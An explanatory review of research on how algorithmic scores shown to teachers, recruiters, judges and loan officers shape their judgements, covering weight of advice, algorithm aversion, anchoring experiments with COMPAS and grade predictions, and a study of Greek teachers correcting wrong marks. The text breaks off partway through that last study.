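# How algorithmic scores shown to human assessors shape their judgement

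## What a displayed score is and how its influence is measured

Schools, employers, courts and welfare agencies make decisions about large numbers of people, and many now show the decision-maker a computed score. A teacher may see a suggested mark beside an essay, a recruiter may see a list of applicants ranked by software, and a judge setting bail may see a risk score. The person still makes the decision, at least formally. A *displayed score* is the number, band or rank that this person sees. An *algorithm*, in this field, is any fixed procedure that produces such a score, from a points table that can be added up by hand to a large language model.

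Research on such displays grew out of two older literatures. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas since the 1950s, and other researchers have studied how pilots and clinicians treat automated aids. Both face the difficulty that a score usually carries some information, so an assessor who changes a decision after seeing it may be making a mistake or correcting one. To tell which, a researcher has to compare how much the assessor's judgement changed with how much the information in the score justified changing it.

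### One application in five forms

In a hypothetical case, 400 people apply to an insurance company for a job as a claims handler. One of them sends a résumé, a covering letter, two references and the answers to a written test. The company can present her application to its recruiter in five ways.

The recruiter can be given *raw information*, the full file without any system's conclusion. Reading 400 files at twenty minutes each takes about 133 hours, and the recruiter will probably not weigh a career gap the same way on Friday afternoon as on Monday morning.

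Software can instead highlight evidence, such as four years in a call centre, a fourteen-month gap between jobs, or a strong test answer on fraud. The recruiter doesn't have to search for this evidence but still draws the conclusion. However, the recruiter does not see what the software passed over, and a gap highlighted in yellow looks more like a problem than the same gap in plain type.

The next form is a probability, say 0.62. Now the software has done the combining as well, and two things drop out of sight. One is the target. Somebody had to choose an outcome to predict, perhaps staying for a year, perhaps a good rating from a manager, and on the screen the choice often shrinks to a word like "fit". For an experiment on business-school admissions, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, defined a student's success as an equal mix of grade average, fellow students'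 respect, the first employer's prestige, and promotions and raises two years after graduation. That is a defensible mix, but a different one would rank the same applicants differently. The other loss is uncertainty. If the 0.62 rests on 50 comparable past employees, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 0.49 to 0.75; with 5,000 the range is 0.61 to 0.63. The recruiter reads 62% either way. (The company also knows only how the people it hired turned out, which no sample size repairs.)

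When a score is shown as a band or colour, the recruiter doesn't have to judge whether 0.62 is high. But if amber covers everything from 0.40 to 0.65, applicants who score 0.41 and 0.64 look identical, while one who scores 0.66 is shown in green.

Finally, the software can recommend an action, such as "do not invite". To turn a probability into a recommendation, someone must decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that the applicant would do well, W the loss from inviting someone who would not, and M the loss from rejecting someone who would. The expected loss is (1 − p)W for inviting and pM for rejecting, so the company should invite whenever p is greater than W / (W + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the applicant at 0.62 is invited. If the company considers a wasted invitation twice as bad, the threshold rises to 0.67 and she is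 rejected. A recruiter who reads "do not invite" sees neither the 0.62 nor how the company weighed the two mistakes, and may well disagree with that weighting.

Colours, verdicts and recommended actions are *decision-ready output*, meaning that someone has already done the interpretation for the assessor. Experiments with fact-checkers and emergency call-takers have tested whether people decide better with the evidence or with the verdict.

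### Why institutions show scores at all

The case for using algorithmic scores starts with the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinical or expert prediction with a statistical rule and found that the rule matched or beat the experts. Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that even simple linear models, which weight a few facts and add them up, did better than experts at clinical diagnosis and at forecasting graduate students' success. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 studies on human health and behaviour, which found algorithms about 10% more accurate on average.

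Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) provide the closest evidence for hiring and admissions in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They collected 25 samples in which a formula and a human judge predicted the same outcome, and the formula used only information the judge could also see. They then compared how well each prediction correlated with the actual outcome (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one).

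| Outcome predicted | Formula | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Success in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing the degree | .47 | .46 |

The formula's lead depends heavily on the outcome being predicted. It is large for job performance and nearly absent for academic outcomes other than grades, though the human figure for those outcomes comes from only 161 students. The strictest correction for overfitting lowers the formula's estimated accuracy to account for its having been tuned to its own sample. With that correction, the lead disappears for two of the five outcomes and reverses for none.

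Experts predict outcomes less accurately than formulas given the same facts, and Kuncel and colleagues attribute this mostly to inconsistency. Experts give a fact more weight for one candidate than for the next, and the variation is mainly noise. Researchers can fit a formula to an expert's past judgements, and that formula predicts outcomes better than the expert does because it applies the expert's own weights consistently.

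An expert may know things that the model does not. A recruiter may know, for example, that one of the referees is the applicant's brother-in-law, or that the applicant spent the fourteen months nursing a parent. But in many of the 25 samples the experts had extra information of this sort and still did worse, and studies that isolate what experts' insight adds to the formula usually find that it adds close to nothing. The one clear exception in the collection is a sample of 38 students, for whom faculty ratings reached .74 and the formula .54. The sample is small, but the raters were academic staff judging academic work, where one would expect real expertise. Kuncel and colleagues also reject the argument that a formula becomes outdated when jobs change, because they hold that the dimensions of job performance have stayed stable. Their evidence for this is descriptions of managers' work from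 the 1950s to the 1990s, which seems thin support for jobs that software is now changing year by year.

All of this compares an expert alone with a formula alone. Judgements an expert makes after seeing the formula's answer require a different measure.

### Weight of advice

The standard measure comes from experiments in which people make an estimate, receive advice and then estimate again:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

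A teacher gives an essay 7 out of 10, sees an algorithm's score of 5 and settles on 6. The weight the teacher gives the algorithm's score is (6 − 7) / (5 − 7) = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the teacher stayed at 7 and 1 if the teacher changed the score to 5.

Moving towards a displayed score is not in itself an error, and it can make the final mark more accurate. Suppose that the teacher's mark and the algorithm's mark each equal the true mark plus an error, and that the errors are independent, average zero and have the same variance σ². A final mark that puts weight w on the algorithm's mark then has an error variance of (1 − w)²σ² + w²σ². This equals σ² at w = 0 and w = 1, and is lowest at w = 0.5, where it is σ²/2. The teacher who went from 7 to 6 therefore made the best use of two equally accurate marks.

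The best weight depends on how accurate each marker is. If the teacher's typical error is twice the algorithm's, the same reasoning gives the algorithm a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Errors are seldom fully independent, since both markers read the same essay and can overrate it because of the same fluent opening. If the errors in this example correlate at 0.5, the algorithm's best weight becomes exactly 1, and the teacher's own mark no longer improves the result. The calculation assumes that neither marker errs systematically. If an algorithm marks one group of pupils two points too low, a teacher who gives it half the weight passes on one of those points.

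*Anchoring* is giving a displayed number more weight than is justified. An assessor can reasonably give half weight to a sound second marker's score, but not to a random number. To show anchoring, experimenters therefore need to know how informative the number was, a problem that the experiments on predicted grades and reoffending address.

People usually give advice too little weight. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the typical weight on another person's advice at 0.30 to 0.35, when 0.5 would be right for a single comparable adviser. In one of the paper's own experiments, some participants got advice from one randomly chosen person and others from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They relied more on the algorithm but underweighted it by much more, because an average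 of 314 estimates should get nearly all the weight.

The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A teacher who goes from 7.0 to 6.5 after seeing a 6.8 has a weight of 2.5, which means very little. Logg and colleagues reset values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment with 69 participants, handles the problem either by keeping only the rounds in which advice and first estimate differ by at least five units, or by fitting one weight to all rounds so that those with wide gaps count for more. Under the five-unit rule, the average weights on an enterprise AI, a personal AI and a human expert differed by less than 0.06, with no significant difference between any two. A change in the cleaning rule could easily produce differences of that size.

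A more basic limit is that the measure needs a first estimate, and a recruiter whose screen opens with the score already on it never makes one. Outside the laboratory, researchers therefore mostly have to compare groups of decisions.

### Relying too much and too little

*Over-reliance* means following an output when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. *Under-reliance* means failing to follow an output when it is right. Average weight of advice measures neither. A teacher who copies the algorithm's score on half the essays and ignores it on the other half has an average weight of 0.5, whether or not the copied scores were the correct ones.

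*Automation bias* is a habit of mind that can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting an automated output without using available evidence against it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, trace the idea to research on aviation and healthcare, where people overlooked contradictory readings or stopped looking for them. They report two explanations from that research: a belief that machines are superior and a reluctance to do the mental work. An assessor can show automation bias without any harm resulting if the output happens to be right.

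*Algorithm aversion* is the reluctance to use an algorithm that forecasts better than the human alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues gave it this name after running five experiments. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers, using the records of real business-school students. Some made 15 practice forecasts and learned how they had done, some saw a statistical model's forecasts, some did both and some did neither. Each then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on the next ten students, at a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

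In the admissions experiments, the model's forecasts correlated .53 with students' results, against .16 for the participants' forecasts. In the first experiment, betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model at work chose it less often than people who had not. Most of those who watched both forecasters saw the model win (610 of 741 across the five experiments). In three of the four experiments that varied what people saw, even those who saw it win were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it at work. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model every time, while seeing the larger human errors lowered confidence in the human only once.

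A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Most scoring systems for assessors allow this by letting them *override* the score, which means making a different decision from the one it implies.

Logg and colleagues found a seemingly opposite effect, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. People give more weight to the same advice when they believe an algorithm produced it. The team asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same estimate, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants who thought the estimate came from an algorithm gave the advice a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 and 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 and 0.26). The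 119 researchers whom the team asked to predict the attraction result expected participants to give more weight to the human advice.

The two findings are more compatible than their names suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were indifferent before they had seen any errors. People seem fairly willing to rely on an algorithm until they see it make mistakes. Their willingness also depends on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

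Teachers and recruiters differ from these participants in two ways. They rarely see a score proved wrong, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done, so one trigger of aversion is often missing. But they are also professionals with views of their own, which may make them rely on a score less. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions and the same advice to 70 people who worked in US national security and to 301 people recruited online. The professionals discounted advice from every source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the amateurs'. That accuracy result rests on three questions, about Tesla deliveries, cyber sanctions and Brexit, so it is weak evidence of how large the loss would be elsewhere.

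### What different comparisons can show

Researchers can study a score's influence by varying whether the score is shown, what its value is or how it is labelled, and each variation tests a different effect.

Comparing decisions made with and without a score measures the total effect of displaying it. If the researcher also knows the right answers, the comparison shows whether accuracy rose or fell, which is what an institution wants to know when deciding whether to buy the system. It does not show why the score had that effect, since assessors may have learned something from it, been anchored by it or spent less time on the file.

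Researchers can measure the influence of a displayed score by showing some assessors a high score and others a low one for the same person. The difference between the two groups' decisions is called *algorithmic sensitivity*. If 54 of 100 recruiters invite an applicant when they see a score of 80, and 40 of 100 invite her when they see a 40, the sensitivity is 14 percentage points. Her file is otherwise identical, so the difference must come from the score. A positive sensitivity does not show that the recruiters made a mistake, because they had reason to believe that the score was informative, and a sensitivity of zero would mean that they had ignored it.

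To test the effect of the source alone, researchers keep the number fixed and change its label, showing "AI" to some assessors and "human expert" to others. Logg's photograph experiment does this, as do three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 citizens and the third with 1,345 civil servants. In the Dutch experiments, participants read a prediction about a person alongside evidence that contradicted it. They followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human expert, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias.

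That conclusion depends on their definition of automation bias as deferring to an algorithm *more* than to a person. Participants who relied too heavily on both would have produced the same result. The experiments do establish that labelling advice as algorithmic gave it no extra authority. The second experiment also tested *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it agrees with a stereotype about the person concerned. Citizens showed this tendency to a similar degree with both kinds of adviser, but the civil servants did not show it. The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality as a predictor, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert.

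These contrasts measure over-reliance only if the researcher also knows which outputs were wrong. In grading or hiring, that is often the hardest thing to find out.

### People with an algorithm against the better of the two alone

When the right answers are known, researchers can test whether a person with an algorithm does better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They express each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average performances measured in standard deviations.

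People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). For tasks in which people chose among set options, as most assessors do, the shortfall was 0.27. The combination did better than the human alone by 0.46 when the human was more accurate than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

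In one set of experiments in the collection, the interface, the type of participant and the AI's accuracy stayed the same while the task changed. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. The combination beats the AI only if people correct its errors more often than they reject its correct answers. They must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors on the birds, but on the reviews they rejected more correct answers than they corrected errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This explanation is plausible, and discouraging for institutions that introduce a score because their assessors are weak.

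The average may not show whether human involvement helps in general. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision, so the data include few other ways of dividing the work. The experiments also varied enormously. Choosing the better of two measured performances after the fact tends to overstate the benchmark slightly when the two are close.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier review using AI agents to find and screen studies and extract the results. By October 26, 2026, the system had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The shortfall is based on only 54 experiments, since few researchers test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight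 outliers. Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, though this analysis was exploratory. The update covers only generative AI and leaves out simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures remain the closer guide for a conventional risk score in a bail file or a ranking from a statistical hiring model.

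## Predictions of student grades and reoffending: tests for anchoring

The evidence for anchoring began with experiments that used irrelevant numbers. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had judges throw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in a written case. Judges who rolled low gave five months on average, compared with eight for those who rolled high.

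A risk score or predicted grade concerns the person the assessor is judging, unlike a roll of dice, which should not influence a criminal sentence. From 2019, several research teams tested whether such scores also act as anchors, mostly by paying people online to predict whether defendants would reoffend or students would pass.

### COMPAS scores, real and altered

COMPAS is commercial software that many US courts use to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Michelle Vaccaro's Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making* (2019), used it as a case study. Vaccaro and Jim Waldo published two experiments on how algorithmic scores affect human judgement.

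In the first, 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. They rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether they would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles, and another also saw the COMPAS scores. A third saw the scores with a warning, modelled on a Wisconsin court ruling, that such scores might overrate the risk of minority defendants. The three groups were right 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of the time, and none of the tested differences was significant. COMPAS itself was right 65% of the time, so the scores seemed to have made no difference.

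The second experiment used the same defendants but altered their COMPAS scores. One group saw every score lowered by three points and the other saw every score raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. The group shown lower scores gave an average risk rating of 3.88, and the group shown higher scores gave an average of 5.96. Vaccaro and Waldo calculated an *anchoring index*, which divides the difference between the groups' ratings by the difference between the scores they saw. The index averaged 57% across the defendants.

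The first design could miss an effect of this size because it compared showing a score with showing none. Suppose a participant's final rating is (1 − w) × own rating + w × displayed score. Showing a score instead of no score then changes the rating by w × (displayed − own). This change is close to zero when the displayed score is close to the participant's own rating, and it can be positive for one defendant and negative for the next. Showing a high score instead of a low one changes the rating by w × (high − low), or 6w when the two scores are six points apart, regardless of the participant's own rating.

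The first experiment also looked for a change in accuracy, but a yes-or-no prediction often stays the same even when the underlying estimate changes. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) measured both predictions and estimates in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*. After seeing a tool's risk estimate, participants moved their own estimates 37% of the way towards it on average, but changed only 10% of their yes-or-no predictions.

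Vaccaro and Waldo's second experiment therefore shows that the displayed score has a large influence. It is less clear that this influence is anchoring, in the sense of giving the number more weight than it deserves. Participants had read that COMPAS uses machine learning to predict reoffending, and they had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the scores. The real scores predicted reoffending about 11 percentage points better than unaided participants did, so giving COMPAS a third or a half of the weight isn't obviously too much.

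### Predicting which students will pass

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give a more exact definition. They treat a decision as a product of three ratios. For a student who will either pass or fail a class:

odds of a pass = (evidence in the file)^α × (evidence in the AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The first two terms compare how probable the evidence would be if the student passes with how probable it would be if the student fails. The prior odds are what the assessor believed before seeing any of it. An ideal reasoner has all three exponents at 1. Anchoring means that β is greater than 1, so that the AI's prediction counts for more than it should and the file for relatively less. (A γ above 1 would be confirmation bias.)

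Their explanation draws on Tversky and Kahneman, who proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop at the first answer that seems plausible, because adjusting takes effort. Later theorists added that stopping early can be a sensible trade of accuracy for time. If that is right, people with more time should move further from a wrong prediction. The adjustment account is still disputed, however. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* tested it strictly and found no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor.

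In the first experiment, 47 people practised on 15 students, learning the correct answer and the AI's prediction after each attempt. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and picked practice cases on which its accuracy matched that figure. Participants then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen. For eight of these students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. Each participant's time limit varied between blocks of the test, at 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The trend is only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

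The second experiment, with 479 participants, tried to put this to use. The AI now used seven facts about each student while participants saw ten, so the participants had something to add. One group worked without the AI, with 25 seconds per student. The other four groups saw the AI's predictions under different time rules.

| Group | Right, all students | Right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
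|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with "low" or "high" confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI alone was right about 60% of the time. Its wrong predictions clearly made participants less accurate, and extra time alone barely helped. The fourth group and the group without AI both had the full 25 seconds for exactly the students in the right-hand column, but the fourth group scored 24 points lower. Participants did noticeably better only when they also learned that the AI's confidence was low. No group got that information without the extra time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the time contributed anything.

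Another result conflicted with the idea that people anchor more when they have less time. The fourth group had only 10 seconds for predictions in which the AI was confident, yet its members agreed with the AI 84% of the time on these, against 88% in the two groups that averaged 17.5 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that getting more time only for doubtful cases had taught people to distrust the AI. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on voice assistants for self-diagnosis, still cites the 10-second and 25-second figures from the smaller first experiment as evidence that time limits increase anchoring.

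### Collins's objection

In the blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) argues that these two experiments don't show a bias. Participants heard that the AI was 85% accurate and then watched it perform at that level for 15 students, but in the test it was right only about 60% of the time. People who relied on it were using information that the researchers had made misleading, and it isn't necessarily irrational to make a worse decision because of false information.

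The size of the problem is easy to work out. Suppose that a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree about a pass or a fail, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

Participants working alone were right 62% of the time. If the AI had been 85% accurate, as the researchers claimed, it would have been right in 78% of disagreements, so participants who believed the claim should usually have deferred to it. At its actual accuracy of 60%, it would be right in only 48% of disagreements, so deferring to it would be about as accurate as choosing at random.

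The same problem affects β. A prediction that is right 85% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, while one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. A participant who trusts the stated 85% and reasons perfectly from it has a β of 1, but an observer who uses the real 60% would calculate a β of about 4.3, since 1.5 to the power of 4.3 is roughly 5.7. Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, and misplaced trust raises agreement just as anchoring does. The effect of time doesn't distinguish the two either, because someone who has had 25 seconds with a file probably has a better opinion of their own, and so a better reason to overrule the AI.

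Collins also points out that when the AI was right, people who saw its predictions did much better than people who didn't, which is why the overall scores were level. He complains that the researchers did not preregister the analysis or publish the data, and he suspects an error in the first experiment's chart, which shows disagreement on the unreversed predictions of only about 10%. That does look low, given that the unaided group in the second experiment gave a different answer from the AI for 38% of students.

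The objection is a convincing criticism of this evidence, but it shows only that these experiments could not have detected anchoring on AI predictions, not that people are free of it. Two kinds of experiment could detect it. In the first, researchers show participants a score they know to be random, so any weight they give it is too much. The wheel experiment did this, but none of the experiments with algorithmic scores described here did. In the second, researchers tell participants the score's true accuracy and compare the weight people give it with the weight that accuracy justifies. Neither Vaccaro and Waldo's experiment with altered scores nor Rastogi's experiment with predictions did this.

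*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) reports an experiment that passes this test. It asked 103 people, most of whom had done jury duty, to predict reoffending for 50 Broward County defendants. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's prediction and were told, accurately, that the program was right for 68% of defendants. They could then change their answer. Their initial answers were right 60.2% of the time and differed from the program's in 1,458 of 5,150 predictions. The program was therefore right in about 64% of the disagreements, so always switching to its answer would have made participants more accurate. They switched in only 340 cases, less than a quarter of the disagreements, and their accuracy rose only to 61.6%.

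People in this experiment gave the advice too little weight. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried telling participants the true outcome after every case, and in another study paying them for correct answers. Neither made them follow the program more, although paying them to follow it did. (Each of these conditions had only 20 people, so a modest effect could have escaped notice.)

Collins thinks that people more often rely on algorithms too little than too much. He reanalysed data from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* on people who had chosen to use a statistical model's forecasts and were allowed to alter them. Those who could change ten forecasts made them worse on average, while those who could adjust the forecasts by at most ten points made them neither better nor worse.

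Grgić-Hlača's result is limited evidence against the anchoring claim, because everyone in that experiment had already committed to an answer before seeing the prediction. If anything could serve as an anchor at that point, it was their own first answer. The result may not apply to a recruiter whose screen opens with the score on it, who sees the score before making a judgement.

### Judging before seeing the score

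If a displayed score works as an anchor, hiding it until the assessor has made a first judgement should reduce its influence. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested this along with several other ways of presenting a score. In the study, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant would miss trial or be rearrested, and 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each participant assessed 40 cases. Some saw no score, some saw the score beside the case, and some made an estimate first, then saw the score and estimated again. Other groups had the score already filled in on the answer form, received an explanation of the score, or learned the outcome after each case.

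Green and Chen measured how much of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the algorithm each display closed. People who saw the score beside the case closed 46% of the gap for defendants and 68% for loans. People who made their own prediction before seeing the score closed 60% and 82%. Their advantage was statistically significant but small. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their average accuracy was 0.782 for defendants and 0.813 for loans, compared with 0.774 and 0.802 for people who saw the score beside the case.

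Reduced anchoring is only one possible reason for the gain. The judge-first group's initial estimates, made before the score for that case appeared, were already better than those of people who never saw scores (0.772 against 0.750 for defendants, 0.799 against 0.757 for loans), and nearly as good as those of people who could see the score. Green and Chen attribute this to training, because people who commit to an estimate and then see the algorithm's answer learn how to estimate the next case. Revising the estimate after seeing the score added about 0.01. Across the different displays, groups that matched the score more often also did better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people did worse because the score influenced them too much.

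Fogliato and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which 531 people assessed offenders from Pennsylvania. About half saw the tool's risk estimate with the case, while the rest answered first and could then revise. If the estimate acted as an anchor, the people who saw it from the start should have ended up closer to it. Instead, their answers differed from the tool's by an average of 16.1 percentage points, compared with 13.3 for those who judged first. Accuracy was almost identical, at 57.4% and 57.6%. Asking people for a second answer right after showing them a score may suggest that they should change the first, which would explain why judging first brought them nearer to the score. Whatever the reason, judging first doesn't reliably protect an assessor's independence.

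Judging first may still help when the output is wrong. In another pair of experiments, participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support reduced their accuracy more when it came before their own judgement than when it came after. This is consistent with Fogliato's result, which averages over a tool that was right about two times in three. An institution may gain little from making assessors judge first if its score is good and makes few bad errors, but it has more reason to do so if it fears occasional serious errors. Judging first also takes longer. In Fogliato's experiment, participants took an average of 14.9 minutes to complete the full set of cases with a first judgement and 11.4 minutes without.

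The most recent parallel comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The study counts a shift towards the AI's estimate as anchoring. But moving some way towards an informative second estimate is usually right, so, as in earlier studies, a shift alone cannot show that the experts moved too far.

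### Knowing when to rely on the score

Making a judgement first would be more useful if people could tell which scores to trust. Green and Chen asked participants afterwards how confident they had been and how accurate they thought the algorithm was, then compared the answers with the results. No display enabled people to evaluate their own performance or the algorithm's accuracy. Confidence was unrelated to performance, except in two of the loan groups, where people who did worse were slightly more confident. In the judge-first groups, people who had happened to see the algorithm do well rated it as *less* accurate.

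Only one group of participants, which saw explanations of loan scores, relied more on the algorithm in cases where its predictions were better. When judging defendants, participants who saw three of the five displays relied more on the algorithm in cases where its predictions were worse.

This test is demanding because even a well-founded forecast of 30% is far off for the three defendants in ten who go on to offend, and nobody reading the files could know which three. Most groups also never learned any outcomes, so they had little information to work with. The group that did learn them performed worst of all those shown a score, because people began to give estimates near 0% or 100%, as if every case were certain. Still, these participants could not spot the algorithm's mistakes, which is the job that institutions give to a human reviewer.

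In the same experiment, people's reliance on the score seemed to depend on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than their unaided estimates, people gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Having people judge before they saw the score cut this difference from 0.38 to 0.07, a larger improvement than any it made in accuracy. However, Fogliato and colleagues looked for a similar racial difference and did not find one.

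### Effects beyond the estimate

Displayed advice can make people less willing to say they don't know, as well as shift their estimates. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could decline to answer. In one, participants with no money at stake declined 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When participants were paid for accuracy, the rate with advice rose only to 7%, though they became more accurate and more likely to override the advice. An unsure recruiter might ask for another reference, and a displayed score could make that request less likely even if it never changed a rating.

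In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021; preprint 2020), Green and Chen studied how people use an estimate once they have it. A loan officer in a public programme, for example, must estimate the risk of default and also decide how much risk to accept to help poorer applicants. Supporters of risk scores generally assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how much risk the officer will accept.

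The experiment's 2,140 participants assessed either defendants awaiting trial or applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and others did not. In each of these groups, a quarter estimated risks and the rest made decisions. Green and Chen separated the tasks because asking decision-makers to estimate risk would have drawn their attention to it. They used the average estimate for each case as a stand-in for the risk decision-makers perceived.

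In the loan task, the score lowered the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. Despite the lower estimates, the rejection rate did not change significantly (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it). People seemed to have become less tolerant of risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection from someone who saw no score and an 18.8% chance from someone who saw one.

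The headline finding, that the score reduced government aid by 8.3%, comes from a simulation built on these results. The simulated rejection rate was 23.2%, which is 8.3 percentage points higher than the 14.9% expected if the score had changed only the risk estimates and not the attitude to risk. Compared with having no score, the score reduced the loans granted by only 1.0 percentage point. Most of the 8.3 points is therefore an increase in aid that did not happen, rather than a fall from the level without a score.

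Another possible reading of the loan result is that people learned from the score which numbers to write, but applicants seemed no more or less risky to them. Participants without a score put the risk of default at 38.5% on average and still approved nearly four applications in five, so their stated percentages may have had little to do with how they decided. Fogliato's participants also used percentages loosely, predicting rearrest for a quarter of the offenders whose risk they had put below 50%. If the score changed only the numbers people wrote, decisions would stay the same while stated risks fell, which would look just like new caution. This is hard to rule out because different people gave the estimates and made the decisions.

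For defendants, the score instead made decisions depend more steeply on perceived risk. Detention became 6.3 percentage points less likely at a perceived risk of 30% and 8.7 points more likely at 60%. Overall detention fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.1%. But black defendants in the data had higher recorded risk on average, and in the simulation the steeper response widened the gap between black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Participants gave no sign of noticing these changes, and those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

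## Greek teachers correcting wrong marks labelled as AI or human

Few participants in the prediction experiments made such judgements for a living. Schools that let software suggest marks rely on teachers to catch its mistakes, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not allow an AI to be the sole marker of a regulated qualification (Williamson, *Principles of AI use in marking*, working paper for Ofqual, 2026). In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested whether working teachers correct a wrong mark, and whether it matters if they think an AI or a human gave it.

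### The experiment

The team recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece, through school e-mail lists, regional boards and professional forums, for an online survey that typically took seven minutes. Each teacher read one student exercise in their own subject, with five answer elements and an on-screen list showing whether each was correct. The teacher also saw a mark of 5 out of 10, which the survey randomly attributed to either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system, and then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

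The displayed mark of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of the five elements right and deserved an 8, while in the lenient version the student had one right and deserved a 2. The researchers devised these errors with a panel that included three educators, rather than taking them from an algorithm, and checked that ChatGPT-4o made similar ones. In each version, the displayed mark and the student's work were the same whether the mark was labelled as AI or human.

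The outcome is the *grading fairness gap*:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

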